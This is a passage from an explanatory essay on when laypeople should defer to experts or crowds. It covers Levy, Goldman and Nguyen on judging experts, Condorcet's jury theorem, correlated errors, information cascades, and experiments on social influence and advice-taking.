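Levy argues that when laypeople investigate a subject that experts have studied extensively, they put their knowledge at risk in two ways. They may come to believe something false, because plenty of the material is misleading in ways only a specialist could see through. Or they may end up with a true belief that they can no longer justify, because they have met many objections they cannot answer. Expertise is also much narrower than people think. A historian who knows the farms and markets of Renaissance Italy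 may be unable to judge a claim about intellectual life in its cities. Like Hardwig, Levy concludes that laypeople usually do better to defer.

One objection is that experts are sometimes badly wrong. Levy accepts that psychologists and other scientists have recently failed to reproduce many published findings, so expert agreement in those fields was less reliable than it seemed. He replies that laypeople would hardly have done better by themselves. The formula partly supports him. If experts are less reliable, *w* is higher and checking becomes more attractive, but someone who rejects true claims almost as often as false ones still gains nothing from checking and would do better to suspend judgement.

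Levy recommends that laypeople do "shallow research", which means consulting mainstream sources written for non-experts to find out whom to believe. Someone who comes across David Irving's denial of the Holocaust can read a popular book by the historian Richard Evans and need not search the German archives. Levy also thinks people can study the evidence itself if they do it in the spirit of a school science lesson. Pupils who test Hooke's law, which relates the stretch of a spring to the force on it, often get the wrong answer, and they sensibly blame their experiment rather than the law. A layperson who fails to confirm the experts' view should likewise suspect her own work first. She will still understand the subject better, and on some questions many different failures to confirm the experts' view could eventually add up to real evidence against it.

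This is how the untrained car buyer should treat her 8% chance of having found a real fault. But Levy admits that he has no method for deciding how much weight to give the experts, and that people can start trusting their own results without noticing. He also concedes that his advice might reduce the benefits of lay research. AIDS activists learned enough virology to influence how scientists studied the disease, and poorly motivated attacks on evolutionary theory pushed biologists to fill gaps in it. Most of these benefits go to other people, so they can justify research that would be a bad bet for the person doing it.

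Ballantyne and colleagues put more emphasis on skill. Their main example is someone who looks out of the window to see whether it is raining. Drops on the glass are good evidence of rain unless the neighbour's faulty sprinkler keeps hitting the window, and a person who doesn't know about the sprinkler cannot tell that her method is poor. Similarly, a web search can be a good check on one subject and a terrible one on another. Beginners become good researchers through teachers, feedback and long practice, which Ballantyne and colleagues call "scaffolding". Someone reading alone at home usually lacks most of these.

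Beginners also misjudge how good they are. In experiments by Carmen Sanchez and David Dunning, participants learned to diagnose patients from symptoms that were helpful but never conclusive. They began cautiously, but after a few cases their confidence rose far above their accuracy. The researchers called this the "beginner's bubble". More research doesn't always correct this overconfidence. Pierre Wantzel proved in the nineteenth century that no one can divide every angle into three equal parts with only a compass and an unmarked straightedge. Amateurs have still spent decades working on supposed solutions and trying to persuade mathematicians that the proof is wrong.

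Ballantyne and colleagues therefore recommend "humble inquiry", in which a person first asks whether she is competent to answer the question and then proceeds with appropriate care. But the people who most need this advice are inside the beginner's bubble and will probably judge themselves competent. Levy thinks that anyone outside their own narrow field runs the same risk, not only beginners. His advice relies less on self-assessment, but it works only for people who can already tell who the experts are.

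### Learning to distrust a good argument

The blogger Scott Alexander found a way to test his own judgement, which proved unreliable. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), later reposted on his blog Slate Star Codex, he describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, whose account of ancient history relied on planets nearly hitting the Earth. The book seemed obviously right to him, then the rebuttals did, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He stopped being persuaded only after reading other cranks. They were convincing too, but they traced Noah's Flood to incompatible causes, such as the fall of Atlantis and a meteor strike, so most of them had to be wrong.

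Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe the professors. He reasoned that if false arguments convince him as often as true ones, then being convinced is no evidence that an argument is true, and he should keep the opinion he started with. In the formula, his *h* and *f* are equal. A check like that, however little effort it takes, can never do better than the better of two unchecked choices, accepting the claim or rejecting it. Other people can use his method too. A reader who finds five incompatible theories convincing has been wrong at least four times, and she can discover this without knowing which theory, if any, is true.

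He goes further than the reasoning allows when he says he would refuse to admit even the slightest possibility that such an argument is right. Keeping an earlier opinion means giving the idea the same small chance as before, not reducing it to zero. He has better grounds for saying that he trusts his own reasoning on most other subjects.

Alexander thinks most people are right to reject arguments for weird-sounding claims, because otherwise politicians, swindlers and smooth-talking lovers could talk them into anything. But what sounds weird depends on where a person grew up, and in some circles it includes the claim that astrology doesn't work. Alexander acknowledges that the habit protects bad beliefs as well as good ones. He suggests that people who lack it are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but are also the only ones who can find out that something everyone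 accepts is wrong. He offers little evidence for either half of this, though the second half is similar to Levy's point that research can benefit people other than the researcher.

### Checking the source

Someone who cannot judge a claim may still be able to judge the person or outlet making it. This often takes less work too, because one check on a newspaper or a doctor can cover hundreds of their later claims.

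Professional fact-checkers leave an unfamiliar website almost at once and search for what others say about it, a technique called lateral reading. Digital Inquiry Group's *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* describes an experiment across an urban school district in which students who learned the technique became significantly better at judging whether online content was credible. Results with adults are more modest. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* (2026) compared training in lateral reading with training in how to search for a specific claim, among 2,666 adults in Germany. Both kinds of training produced small improvements, some too small to distinguish from chance, and two weeks later the trained groups were not clearly better than the untrained one. Neither kind backfired, so the trouble that Aslett and colleagues found may come from searching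 without guidance rather than from searching itself.

Lateral reading can rule out a bad website, but choosing between two qualified experts who disagree is harder. The Applied Epistemology Project's *Playing the Expert* (2023) describes a "Deference View", according to which a layperson who takes sides in such a dispute may as well flip a coin. The philosopher Alvin Goldman was more hopeful. In *Experts* (2001), he examined five kinds of evidence a novice might use to decide which of two experts to trust, though he found problems with all of them.

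A novice will struggle to judge the experts' arguments directly. Many of the premises are "esoteric", meaning that only someone trained in the field can tell whether they are true, and she also can't judge how strongly the premises support the conclusion. She may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman thinks this is some evidence that the first expert has greater expertise. It is weak evidence, because a practised debater or a well-coached witness can seem to have an answer for everything. It would not have helped Alexander, since both sides of the Velikovsky dispute always seemed to have a devastating reply.

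She could also ask how many other experts agree with each side. But Goldman shows that more people agreeing adds no evidence if they would have agreed whether or not the claim was true, as a guru's followers would.

Degrees, licences and the opinions of colleagues are easier to find out about. Goldman treats these as a form of agreement among experts, because established members of a field certify newcomers who have mastered what the field considers basic. If the field is unsound, its certificates are worth little. Ward (2016), in *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority*, gives the example of the English murder case *R v Dallagher*. A witness who claimed expertise in the new "science" of ear prints told the jury he was "absolutely convinced" that marks on the victim's window came from the defendant's ear. The judge told the jurors they could convict on this evidence alone if they were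 sure it was correct. The Court of Appeal later ordered a new trial, and prosecutors dropped the charges when DNA from the mark turned out to be someone else's. Ward points out that experts in parts of forensic science and psychology vouch for one another even though nobody has rigorously tested the assumptions they share. Laypeople and courts may find this very hard to discover.

Evidence about an expert's interests is often the easiest for an outsider to use. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have chosen more promising drugs to study, so bias may not explain the whole gap, but a patient still has good reason to take it into account. Such evidence is less helpful when both experts have something to gain, or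 when everyone in a field does. Researchers who compete with neighbouring fields for money may all exaggerate their results, and an outsider will struggle to detect this because everyone she might ask has the same motive.

Goldman thought that an expert's track record might be the best evidence of all. But a novice would seem to need some other way of finding the answers to check that record, and if she had one she would hardly need the expert. Worsnip also raises this difficulty in *Deference to Experts*. Goldman replies that questions can become easier to answer with time. Ordinary people in 2000 could not work out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there that day will be able to see whether the prediction was right. Similarly, a driver who has no idea how to repair an engine can tell whether it runs after the mechanic has worked on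 it. Such successes are seldom lucky guesses. A doctor who finds the right drug, for example, has picked it from thousands.

A person's good record also supports trust in the people they vouch for. If a surgeon's patients keep recovering, her record gives a novice some reason to trust the surgeons she trained and the colleagues she recommends. Credentials can therefore be useful to a novice, especially when the people who issue them have proved themselves in ways that outsiders can see.

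But novices often cannot get a track record. Goldman points out that jurors cannot look up how often witnesses have been right in the past. Some predictions also take too long to come true. An expert on storing nuclear waste may make a claim about the next ten thousand years, and nobody deciding whether to believe it will live long enough to see if it was right. A novice without a track record has to combine weaker signs, and may have good reason to lean only slightly towards one side.

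### Fields where only experts can recognise experts

The philosopher Elijah Millgram doubts that outsiders can choose their experts responsibly. He says every field has its own standards for arguments, so only people who are already experts in a field can recognise a good argument in it. Nguyen (2018), in *Expertise and the fragmentation of intellectual autonomy*, replies that experts are people who reliably produce good results, and that outsiders can often recognise a good result without understanding how anyone achieved it. He calls this a litmus test. For example, we can find out whether someone is an expert axe-thrower by asking her to hit a target.

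Some litmus tests work for a whole field but not for its individual members. Nguyen cannot assess what any particular aeronautical engineer says, but he trusts the field because planes do not generally fall out of the sky. He can then use the field's own rankings to choose between engineers. Other fields have no obvious test of their own but contribute to fields that do. Most people cannot understand theoretical physics, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see whether a reactor works. Nguyen takes this idea of "indirect calibration" from the philosopher Philip Kitcher.

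The same links can also justify distrust. If every field that borrowed from some branch of economics began to fail its own tests, an outsider could reasonably doubt that branch without reading any of it. The method is coarse, however. A working reactor supports the nuclear physics its designers used, but it is little evidence for theories of the early universe, which may come from the same university department. And an outsider usually has to ask an expert which theories the engineers used.

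Some fields have neither a test that outsiders can apply nor a link to another field that has one. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls these "cognitive islands" and thinks morality and art are plausible examples. Someone who wants better taste in painting has to use her present taste to choose a critic to learn from. If her taste is bad, she may pick a critic who shares its faults. His advice will then strengthen them and make her more confident when she chooses the next critic. Nguyen calls this trap a runaway echo chamber. She may never discover that she chose a bad critic, whereas she would eventually discover a bad mechanic when her car broke down. Nguyen does not think expert advice on such subjects is useless, because people still have some means of finding good advisers.

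## When agreement among many people is evidence

Someone who cannot judge a claim, or the person making it, can still count how many people accept it. A large majority can be very strong evidence or no better than one person's word, depending mostly on how its members came to agree.

### Condorcet's theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, showed in 1785 how a majority can be much more reliable than its members. He considered a group voting on two answers, one of which is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives his result in modern terms. It assumes that everyone has the same chance *p* of being right, which is more than one half, and that people are right or wrong independently of one another. The majority's chance of being right then increases as the group grows, approaching 100%.

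For an odd number of people *n*, the chance that the majority is right is

Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of *n*, and each term is the chance that exactly *k* of them are right. Suppose nine people are each right 70% of the time. The chances that exactly five, six, seven, eight or nine of them are right are about 17.2%, 26.7%, 26.7%, 15.6% and 4.0%, so the majority is right about 90% of the time. The theorem also implies that a majority does worse than its individual members when each is wrong more often than right. If each of the nine is right only 40% of the time, because the question tends to mislead people, their majority is right only 27% of the time, and a bigger group would do even worse.

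If nine people judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time. That figure is an average over all the ways the vote could split, and a particular vote can be much better or worse evidence. If the two answers seemed equally likely beforehand, and people are equally good at recognising either, each vote for an answer multiplies the odds in its favour by 7/3 and each vote against divides them by 7/3, so only the margin matters. After a five to four vote, the winning answer is 70% likely to be right, the same as with one person's opinion. After a unanimous vote, the odds that it is right are about 2,000 to 1.

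By the same arithmetic, a vote of 504 to 496 is as convincing as a vote of 8 to 0, if the assumptions hold. But a thousand independent people who are each right 70% of the time would almost never split so evenly, so such a vote is a reason to suspect that the assumptions are false.

### Errors that people share

The Stanford Encyclopedia entry points out that people's judgments may not be independent even when they do not influence one another. Voters who never meet may still have seen the same evidence, learned the same concepts and methods, or sat in the same hot and noisy room. Any of these that misleads one voter will probably mislead the others.

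In *Should Agents Be Immodest?*, Daoust imagines a permanent jury of 99 people who see the same evidence and vote without discussing it. If a lying witness seems honest, most of them may reach the wrong verdict even though nobody copied anyone else. Suppose the evidence is misleading in one trial out of ten. Each juror is right 75% of the time in ordinary trials and 25% of the time in misleading ones, an average of 70%. Nine such jurors reach the right verdict about 86% of the time, compared with 90% for nine independent jurors who are each right 70% of the time. But a jury of a million would still be right only 90% of the time, because it would get nearly every ordinary trial right and nearly every misleading one wrong.

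Condorcet's conclusion assumes that jurors' errors are unrelated and that each juror is right more often than not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it is almost never reasonable to assume both about the same set of cases. Theorists have tried to defend the conclusion by looking separately at each kind of trial, since jurors' remaining errors may well be unrelated among trials with the same evidence. But this requires each juror to be right more often than not in every kind of trial, and jurors aren't when the evidence is misleading.

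Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a more modest theorem from assumptions that are easier to defend, and concluded that "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups". A version in the Stanford Encyclopedia allows for people doing worse than chance on some questions, provided that they beat chance by any given amount at least as often as they fall short by that amount. The jurors in the example meet this condition. Dietrich and Spiekermann add that their result restores the importance of education and deliberation, which seem unnecessary if a big enough crowd is infallible. In the example, adding jurors cannot raise the 90% ceiling, but questioning witnesses better could.

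Shared error has a similar effect on numerical estimates, such as guesses at the length of a river. Averaging *m* independent estimates divides the variance of the error, a measure of its typical size, by *m*. If the errors of *n* estimates have a correlation of *r* with one another, averaging them multiplies the variance by (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* instead. Setting the two results equal gives the number of independent estimates that the *n* correlated ones are worth:

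*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

| Number of estimates | Worth if *r* = 0 | Worth if *r* = 0.01 | Worth if *r* = 0.1 | Worth if *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

A correlation of 0.1 between people's errors is weak and would be hard to notice in any two people, but it makes 100 estimates only as good as about 9 independent ones. Adding more people never raises that number above 1/*r*, which is 10 here. Ten people who learned about rivers from ten unrelated sources would therefore do slightly better than a thousand people whose errors are correlated at 0.1. So someone who wants a better estimate should usually look for people who would make different mistakes before looking for more people.

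### Whether followers add anything

Copying is the most obvious way to share an error. Many philosophers accept that an opinion adds no support if it depends entirely on one already counted, and Goldman's point about the guru's followers is one case of this principle. Thomas Kelly, who accepts it, argues that the intellectual case for Islam would be no stronger today if birth rates in Muslim countries had been twice as high.

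*Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, by Alves and Posselt, reviews the dispute that followed. David Coady (not C. A. J. Coady, who wrote about testimony) criticised Goldman's argument. Jennifer Lackey, who devised the alien notebook example, later rejected the principle itself. If Coady and Lackey are right, a novice has more reason to side with the majority of experts, even when many of those experts rely on one another.

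In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett explains Lackey's argument through a student who cheats in a logic exam. She peeks at the answers of three classmates who are equally good at logic. Anna has one answer, and Beth and Chad have another. The majority seems to favour Beth and Chad's answer, until the student remembers seeing Chad copy from Beth.

Lackey replies that the value of Chad's agreement depends on how he copied. If he checked Beth's working first, his agreement is some evidence that her answer is right, because a checked answer is more likely to be right than an unchecked one. If he only considered whether Beth was good at logic, his copying is still some evidence that she is. If he copied blindly, his answer adds no evidence, but Lackey attributes this to his irrationality. He would have copied anyone, so he is not Beth's epistemic peer (someone equally well placed to judge the question).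 She concludes that we can explain all three cases without saying that dependent opinions add no evidence.

Barnett answers with an example in which everybody is rational and nobody copies. Millions of people tell a chicken's sex from its strut, and Dawn tells it from how the bird moves its head. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. Dawn judges a particular chicken to be female, and the millions judge it to be male. An onlooker should think the two equally likely, because one method has failed and there is no reason to think it was Dawn's rather than theirs. The millions' agreement counts for no more than one person's judgment, even though they are all as competent as Dawn and may have discovered their method separately.

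According to Barnett, the value of agreement as evidence depends on whether an observer could have predicted it. If the observer could have been certain beforehand that Chad would believe whatever Beth believed, his opinion adds nothing to Beth's. But two reliable people will often agree simply because both are right, so predictability alone is not quite the right test for partial dependence. Barnett therefore calls their opinions completely independent if Beth's answer doesn't change the chance of Chad's, both when we assume the claim is true and when we assume it is false.

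Suppose Beth is right five times in six, so her answer alone is about 83% likely to be correct.

- If Chad copies blindly, it is still 83% likely after he agrees.
- If he copies but has an even chance of catching any mistake, and never spoils a right answer, it rises to 91%. He agrees with her in all of the ten cases out of twelve in which she is right, and in one of the two in which she is wrong.
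- If he is as good as Beth and works independently, it rises to 96%. They are both right in 25 cases out of 36 and both wrong in one.

Agreement can be even stronger evidence than this if two people have complementary strengths. If Beth is weak only where Chad is strong, they will hardly ever make the same mistake, so an answer they share is almost certainly right.

Barnett can accept most of what Lackey says about careful copiers. Until we know what Chad thought of Beth, his copying is evidence that he found her reliable. Once we know he found her reliable, the copying adds nothing, and we would have just as much reason to trust Beth if Chad had been ill and missed the exam. This seems right, and it makes the dispute smaller than it first looks. A follower's agreement adds evidence only to the extent that he checked the claim or the person he follows.

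The same reasoning applies when people agree because one of them persuaded the other. Chad's being convinced by Beth's argument is evidence for her claim if he would have seen through a bad argument, but not if she is so charming that she would have convinced him anyway. A novice who hears that most experts agree therefore needs some idea of how many would have objected if the claim had been false. That is easier to guess in a field where people build their reputations by refuting one another than in one where students depend on a single teacher for jobs.

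### How a cascade starts

Even people who think carefully can end up copying earlier choices and ignoring their own information, and then their agreement adds no new evidence. Economists call this an information cascade. Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, published models of it in 1992.

Suppose people are buying water filters one after another, choosing between brands A and B. One brand is better, and at the start each is equally likely to be the better one. Every buyer gets a private tip from a friend, which is right two times in three. Buyers can see what earlier buyers chose but not what their friends told them. When the evidence is evenly balanced, a buyer follows her own tip. Now suppose B is the better filter, but the first two tips happen to be wrong.

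1. The first buyer's tip favours A, so she buys A. Everyone who sees this can work out what her tip was.
2. The second buyer's tip also favours A, so he buys A. If his tip had favoured B, the evidence would have been balanced and he would have bought B, so his choice reveals his tip too.
3. The third buyer's tip favours B. She knows of two tips for A and one for B, which makes A twice as likely as B to be the better filter. She buys A.
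4. The fourth buyer realises that the third would have bought A whatever her tip was, so he learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position as she was, and he buys A as well.
5. Every later buyer reasons in the same way.

After a hundred sales, about two thirds of the buyers have probably had a tip in favour of B, but nobody can see this, so A looks like the unanimous choice.

The first two tips are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. Otherwise they cancel out, and the next two buyers start afresh. So one in five cascades forms on the wrong filter. By the tenth buyer, a cascade has formed 98% of the time. If people toss a coin when the evidence is balanced, two in seven cascades are wrong, because the second buyer's choice is then weaker evidence of her tip.

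A buyer who relied only on her own tip would be right two times in three, while a cascade of any length is right 80% of the time, so joining the cascade is sensible for her. The group does badly only compared with what its members know collectively. If 99 buyers had each voted by their own tip, the majority would have been right more than 999 times in 1,000. The cascade is about as accurate as the majority of just five independent voters.

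Barnett's test correctly implies that the choices from the third buyer onwards add no evidence, because anyone who understood the situation could have predicted them all. Yet unlike a guru's followers, these buyers weigh everything they know and would have acted differently if the earlier choices had been different. So even when followers think carefully, their agreement may not be evidence.

A cascade rests on so little information that a little more can break it. If a magazine published one equally reliable tip in favour of B, the known evidence would favour A by only one tip. The next buyer whose own tip favoured B would find the evidence balanced and buy B, so people's choices would again reveal their own tips. A cascade also depends on people seeing choices without hearing the reasons. If the third buyer had mentioned that her friend recommended B, the fourth could have used that tip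 as evidence.

*Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997) tested whether real people behave like this. The experimenters picked one of two urns without revealing which. Each participant saw a private draw from it, and then they took turns announcing which urn they thought it was. They heard the earlier guesses but did not see other people's draws, and they earned money for a correct guess. In most rounds where the early guesses made it rational to follow them, people did, and a cascade formed.

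The experiment shows that cascades can arise even when people are paid only to be right and gain nothing by fitting in. It is weaker evidence about cascades outside the laboratory, where people seldom know how reliable other people's information is. Later experiments have measured how readily people disregard their own information and follow other people's choices.

### When people see one another's estimates

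A choice between two filters reveals very little of what the buyer knows. A numerical estimate reveals more, so we might expect people who see one another's estimates to learn from them without falling into a cascade. Two well-known experiments seem to have conflicting results on whether they do.

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, divided 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12. The students answered six questions, such as how many murders the police had registered in Switzerland in 2006, and gave five estimates in a row for each. On two questions they didn't see the others' answers. On two they saw the group's average after each round, and on two they saw everyone's estimates. They earned money only for being close to the truth.

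When the students saw other people's answers, their estimates moved much closer together, but the group's overall error hardly changed. The true answer also ended up nearer the edge of the range of estimates, and the students grew more confident than those who had seen nothing. Lorenz and colleagues concluded that even this mild influence undermined the wisdom of the crowd.

An identity that they use, the "diversity prediction theorem", helps to show what went wrong. It says that

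squared error of the group's average = average squared error of the individuals − variance of their estimates

Suppose the true number is 100 and two people guess 80 and 130. Their average is 105, which has a squared error of 25. The individuals' squared errors are 400 and 900, averaging 650, and the variance of the guesses is 625. After seeing each other's guesses, they change them to 102 and 108. The average is still 105, with a squared error of 25, but the individuals' average squared error is now 34 and the variance only 9. Both people have become far more accurate, but an outsider who hears 102 and 108 will probably think the true number lies between them, when it is below both.

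Much the same must have happened in Zurich. If the variance fell sharply and the group's error barely changed, the individuals' average error must have fallen too. So the influence helped the typical student, had little effect on the group's average, and misled anyone who took close agreement as a sign of accuracy. The main finding is that the influence made the crowd a worse source of advice, which is easy to misread as everyone's answers getting worse.

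In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) randomly assigned people to networks of 40, which determined whose answers they could see, or to a control group that saw no one else's answers. In the decentralised networks everyone had the same number of connections, while in the centralised ones one person had far more influence than the rest. Becker's doctoral thesis (2018), which has the same title, reports that influence could make the group's average more accurate, but only in the decentralised networks. In the centralised ones, the result depended on how accurate the central person was.

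The average guess in a decentralised network can improve because some people revise their guesses more than others. Suppose again that the truth is 100, and two people guess 100 and 140, so the average is 120. If both move halfway towards the average, to 110 and 130, the average stays at 120. But if the person who guessed 100 doesn't move and the other moves to 130, the average falls to 115. Becker and colleagues found that people with larger errors tended to revise their estimates more, which pulled the average towards the truth. A very influential person can overwhelm this effect, because everyone else moves towards her guess whether or not it is right.

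The shape of the network cannot explain the whole difference between the two experiments, because the Zurich groups were decentralised too, with everyone seeing the same average or the same full list. Lorenz and colleagues had only 24 sets of group answers for each condition, so they could easily have missed a modest improvement in the average, and the group's error did fall slightly. They also counted the loss of diversity and the growth in confidence as harm, whereas Becker and colleagues focused on how close the average came to the truth, so the two findings can both be right.

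How far a crowd starts from the truth also matters. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) re-analysed four experiments with 2,885 people in total and found that the effect of a centralised network depends on how the first estimates are distributed. *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds* (2020), an earlier version of the study, explains that a crowd whose estimates already centre on the truth has nothing to gain from influence. A crowd that starts off centre may gain from giving some people more weight than others.

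The Zurich figures suggest how that could happen. Switzerland had 184 people per square kilometre, but a few enormous guesses pulled the students' average up to 2,644. Across all the questions, the ordinary average was closer to the truth than an individual's first estimate only about 21% of the time, so on questions like these a group would usually have done better to follow one member picked at random than to use its average. Lorenz and colleagues avoided the problem in their analysis by using the geometric mean, which huge guesses distort much less. For the population density, it was 132. But the students who saw an average saw the ordinary one. It was usually too high, while their typical guesses were too low, so it happened to draw them towards the truth. Lorenz and colleagues warn that this might not happen with other questions.

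*Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) models the Zurich results mathematically and reaches a similar conclusion. In the model, groups that start far from the truth generally benefit from stronger influence, while groups that start close to it drift away. People asking a crowd for advice seldom know which kind of group they have, because they would need to know the answer already. They also can't tell from how closely its members agree. According to *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, people who see one another's estimates move towards the most common values, so a biased crowd gathers more tightly around a wrong answer. Its members' first private estimates would give an outsider a better idea of how uncertain they were.

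## When copying is the better bet, and whether people take it

A crowd can also mislead because its choices are out of date. Last year's diners may have picked the right restaurant, but the chef may have left since. A newcomer can copy their choice or gather new information. In *Lone wolf or herd animal?*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) worked out when each is the better bet and ran an experiment to see what people do.

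### Copying when things may have changed

Suppose a town has two restaurants, and its best chef works at one of them. Nine residents each hear a rumour about which one. Each rumour is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, and each resident eats at the restaurant their rumour names. A year later, the chef is still at the same restaurant with probability *p*, and otherwise has moved to the other one. A resident who wants to find the chef can either hear one new rumour, also 70% accurate, or recall where all nine residents ate last year.

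By Condorcet's formula, the majority of the nine was right with probability *Q*, which is about 90%. Copying that majority now works in two cases. Either it was right and the chef stayed, or it was wrong and the chef has since moved to the restaurant it picked. So copying is right with probability

*pQ* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *Q*)

With *Q* = 0.901, this comes to 0.099 + 0.802*p*. It equals the 0.7 accuracy of a fresh rumour when *p* = 0.601/0.802, or about 0.75.

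| Chance that the chef has stayed (*p*) | Copying last year's majority | Doing the opposite | Hearing a fresh rumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 82% | 18% | 70% |
| 0.75 | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 58% | 42% | 70% |
| 0.1 | 18% | 82% | 70% |

If the chef nearly always moves, last year's majority becomes useful again as a guide to where not to eat. A resident who hears a fresh rumour doesn't become more accurate by also remembering last year's, because the newer one is better evidence whenever the two conflict.

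A larger crowd does little to make up for old information. With three residents instead of nine, the break-even point is about 0.85. With a crowd so large that its majority was certain to be right, the break-even point is still 0.7, because the chef may have moved since.

In the model, neither kind of information takes any effort to get. In practice, a fresh look usually takes more effort than copying, which makes copying more attractive. If the extra effort were as bad as losing five percentage points of accuracy, the two options would be equally good at about 0.69.

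The break-even point can also show how long other people's choices stay useful. If the chef has a 5% chance of switching restaurants each year, the chance that she is at her original restaurant after *t* years is (1 + 0.9ᵗ)/2. That is 77% after six years and 74% after seven. A six-year-old majority of nine is therefore still slightly better than a fresh rumour, but a seven-year-old one is slightly worse.

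### Lone wolves and herd animals

Duffy and colleagues gave 144 students in Pittsburgh the same problem, with two abstract states in place of the restaurants. The students sat in groups of nine and played 96 rounds. In half the rounds *p* was 0.6, and taking a fresh private signal was the better choice. In the other half *p* was either 0.9 or 0.1, depending on the session, and looking at the group's earlier guesses was better. The students knew the value of *p*, and after each round they saw what both sources would have shown them.

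Copying is worthwhile only if the people being copied used their own information. Here they did so 98% of the time, and 77% would have been enough.

On average, the students picked the better source 79% of the time. About 63% had no strong leaning, including 21.5% who picked the better source in every round. Another 19% were "lone wolves", who took the private signal in at least three quarters of rounds, and 17% were "herd animals", who looked at the group's guesses at least that often. These two leanings cancelled out across the whole group. Seventeen students never switched sources, split almost evenly between always taking the private signal and always looking at the group's guesses.

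Both leanings cost students money. On a scale from the worst possible expected payoff to the best, students without a strong leaning fell 6% short of the best, herd animals 14% and lone wolves 20%. Lone wolves did worst partly because they more often misused the information they had chosen.

A student who always copies looks perfectly rational when *p* is 0.9, and her mistake shows only when *p* falls to 0.6. If Duffy and colleagues had judged each student in only one setting, they would have counted 48% as perfect rather than 21.5%. They think the strong leanings are at least partly lasting habits, not just slips, because 48 rounds of feedback in each setting gave students plenty of chances to learn. But they cannot tell whether a lone wolf dislikes relying on others or just follows a rule of thumb, such as always using a map instead of asking the way.

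### A bias that shrank

Earlier experiments had suggested that people generally rely too much on themselves. In most of these experiments, which studied information cascades, participants saw both a private draw and a list of other people's earlier guesses. In *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (2008; journal version 2010), Weizsäcker pooled 13 of the experiments and estimated which guess would have paid best in each situation. When people should have followed others against their own draw, they earned 53% of the possible payoff, hardly more than they would have by tossing a coin. The average participant abandoned her own draw only if the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1, whereas someone who weighed all the information correctly would do so as soon as it was more likely wrong than right.

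Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment also called *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, found a flaw in this analysis. The experimenters had told participants how accurate their draws were, but Weizsäcker estimated the accuracy from the draws that happened to come up. In a small experiment, bad luck can make good draws look poor, so a participant who sensibly trusts her draw seems to be making a mistake. In four of the experimental set-ups, the estimates could even imply that the first player, who had only her own draw to go on, should have guessed against it. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also tried the method on simulated players who understood the odds correctly and only made occasional slips, and they looked biased too.

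They then repeated the analysis with the true accuracies, using 30,683 decisions from a slightly different set of 13 experiments.

| | Weizsäcker | Ziegelmeyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How often people followed others when they should | 44% | 60% |
| Chance of being wrong at which people gave up their own draw | 68% | 61% |

By the new measure, people earned 87% of what the best choice would have brought them when they should have followed others, and 93% when they should have followed their own draw. The gap between the 87% and Weizsäcker's 53% is smaller than it seems. Tossing a coin earns about half the prize, so his figure must be a share of the full prize, which nobody could have won every time. Still, the correction leaves only a moderate bias. In a later experiment with almost 20,000 decisions, the same three researchers found almost no bias.

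Cascade games also make too much self-reliance easier to detect than too much copying. After the first few turns, following others is nearly always right, so someone who copies out of habit looks like a good reasoner, and someone who habitually trusts their own judgment looks stubborn. This may explain why Duffy and colleagues found no overall bias when they made both mistakes equally possible.

### How much weight people give to advice

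Evidence of self-reliance also comes from outside cascade games. Morin, Jacquet and colleagues (2021), in *Social information use and social information waste*, reviewed experiments with adults on five kinds of task. They counted 45 studies in which people clearly used social information too little, or 49 counting ambiguous cases. Only three to five studies found the opposite bias or none.

In one experiment, people chose repeatedly between two options with unpredictable rewards. Of the 55 participants, 20 never looked at free information about other people's choices, although it would have helped them. In another kind of task, people design virtual arrowheads and test them on simulated hunts. They readily look at other players' designs when this is free. When they must choose between seeing those designs and seeing how their own hunt went, they mostly choose their own hunt, although copying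 would get better results.

Morin and colleagues acknowledge that the count does not measure how common the bias is. They looked for studies that report a bias, and researchers who were not interested in the question may have had relevant results without mentioning them.

The most precise evidence comes from advice-taking. A participant makes an estimate, sees someone else's, and may then revise her own. The "weight of advice" is how far she moves, as a share of the distance between the two estimates:

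(final estimate − first estimate)/(advice − first estimate)

If someone guesses that a river is 600 kilometres long, hears 1,000 from an adviser and changes her answer to 756, she has moved 156 of the 400 kilometres towards the advice, giving it a weight of 0.39. That is also the average weight in Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which combined 129 datasets from 17,296 people. Two people picked at random are equally likely to be the better judge, so on average they should give advice a weight of 0.5. Morin and colleagues list 40 advice-taking experiments, and in every one the weight was below 0.5 in at least one condition.

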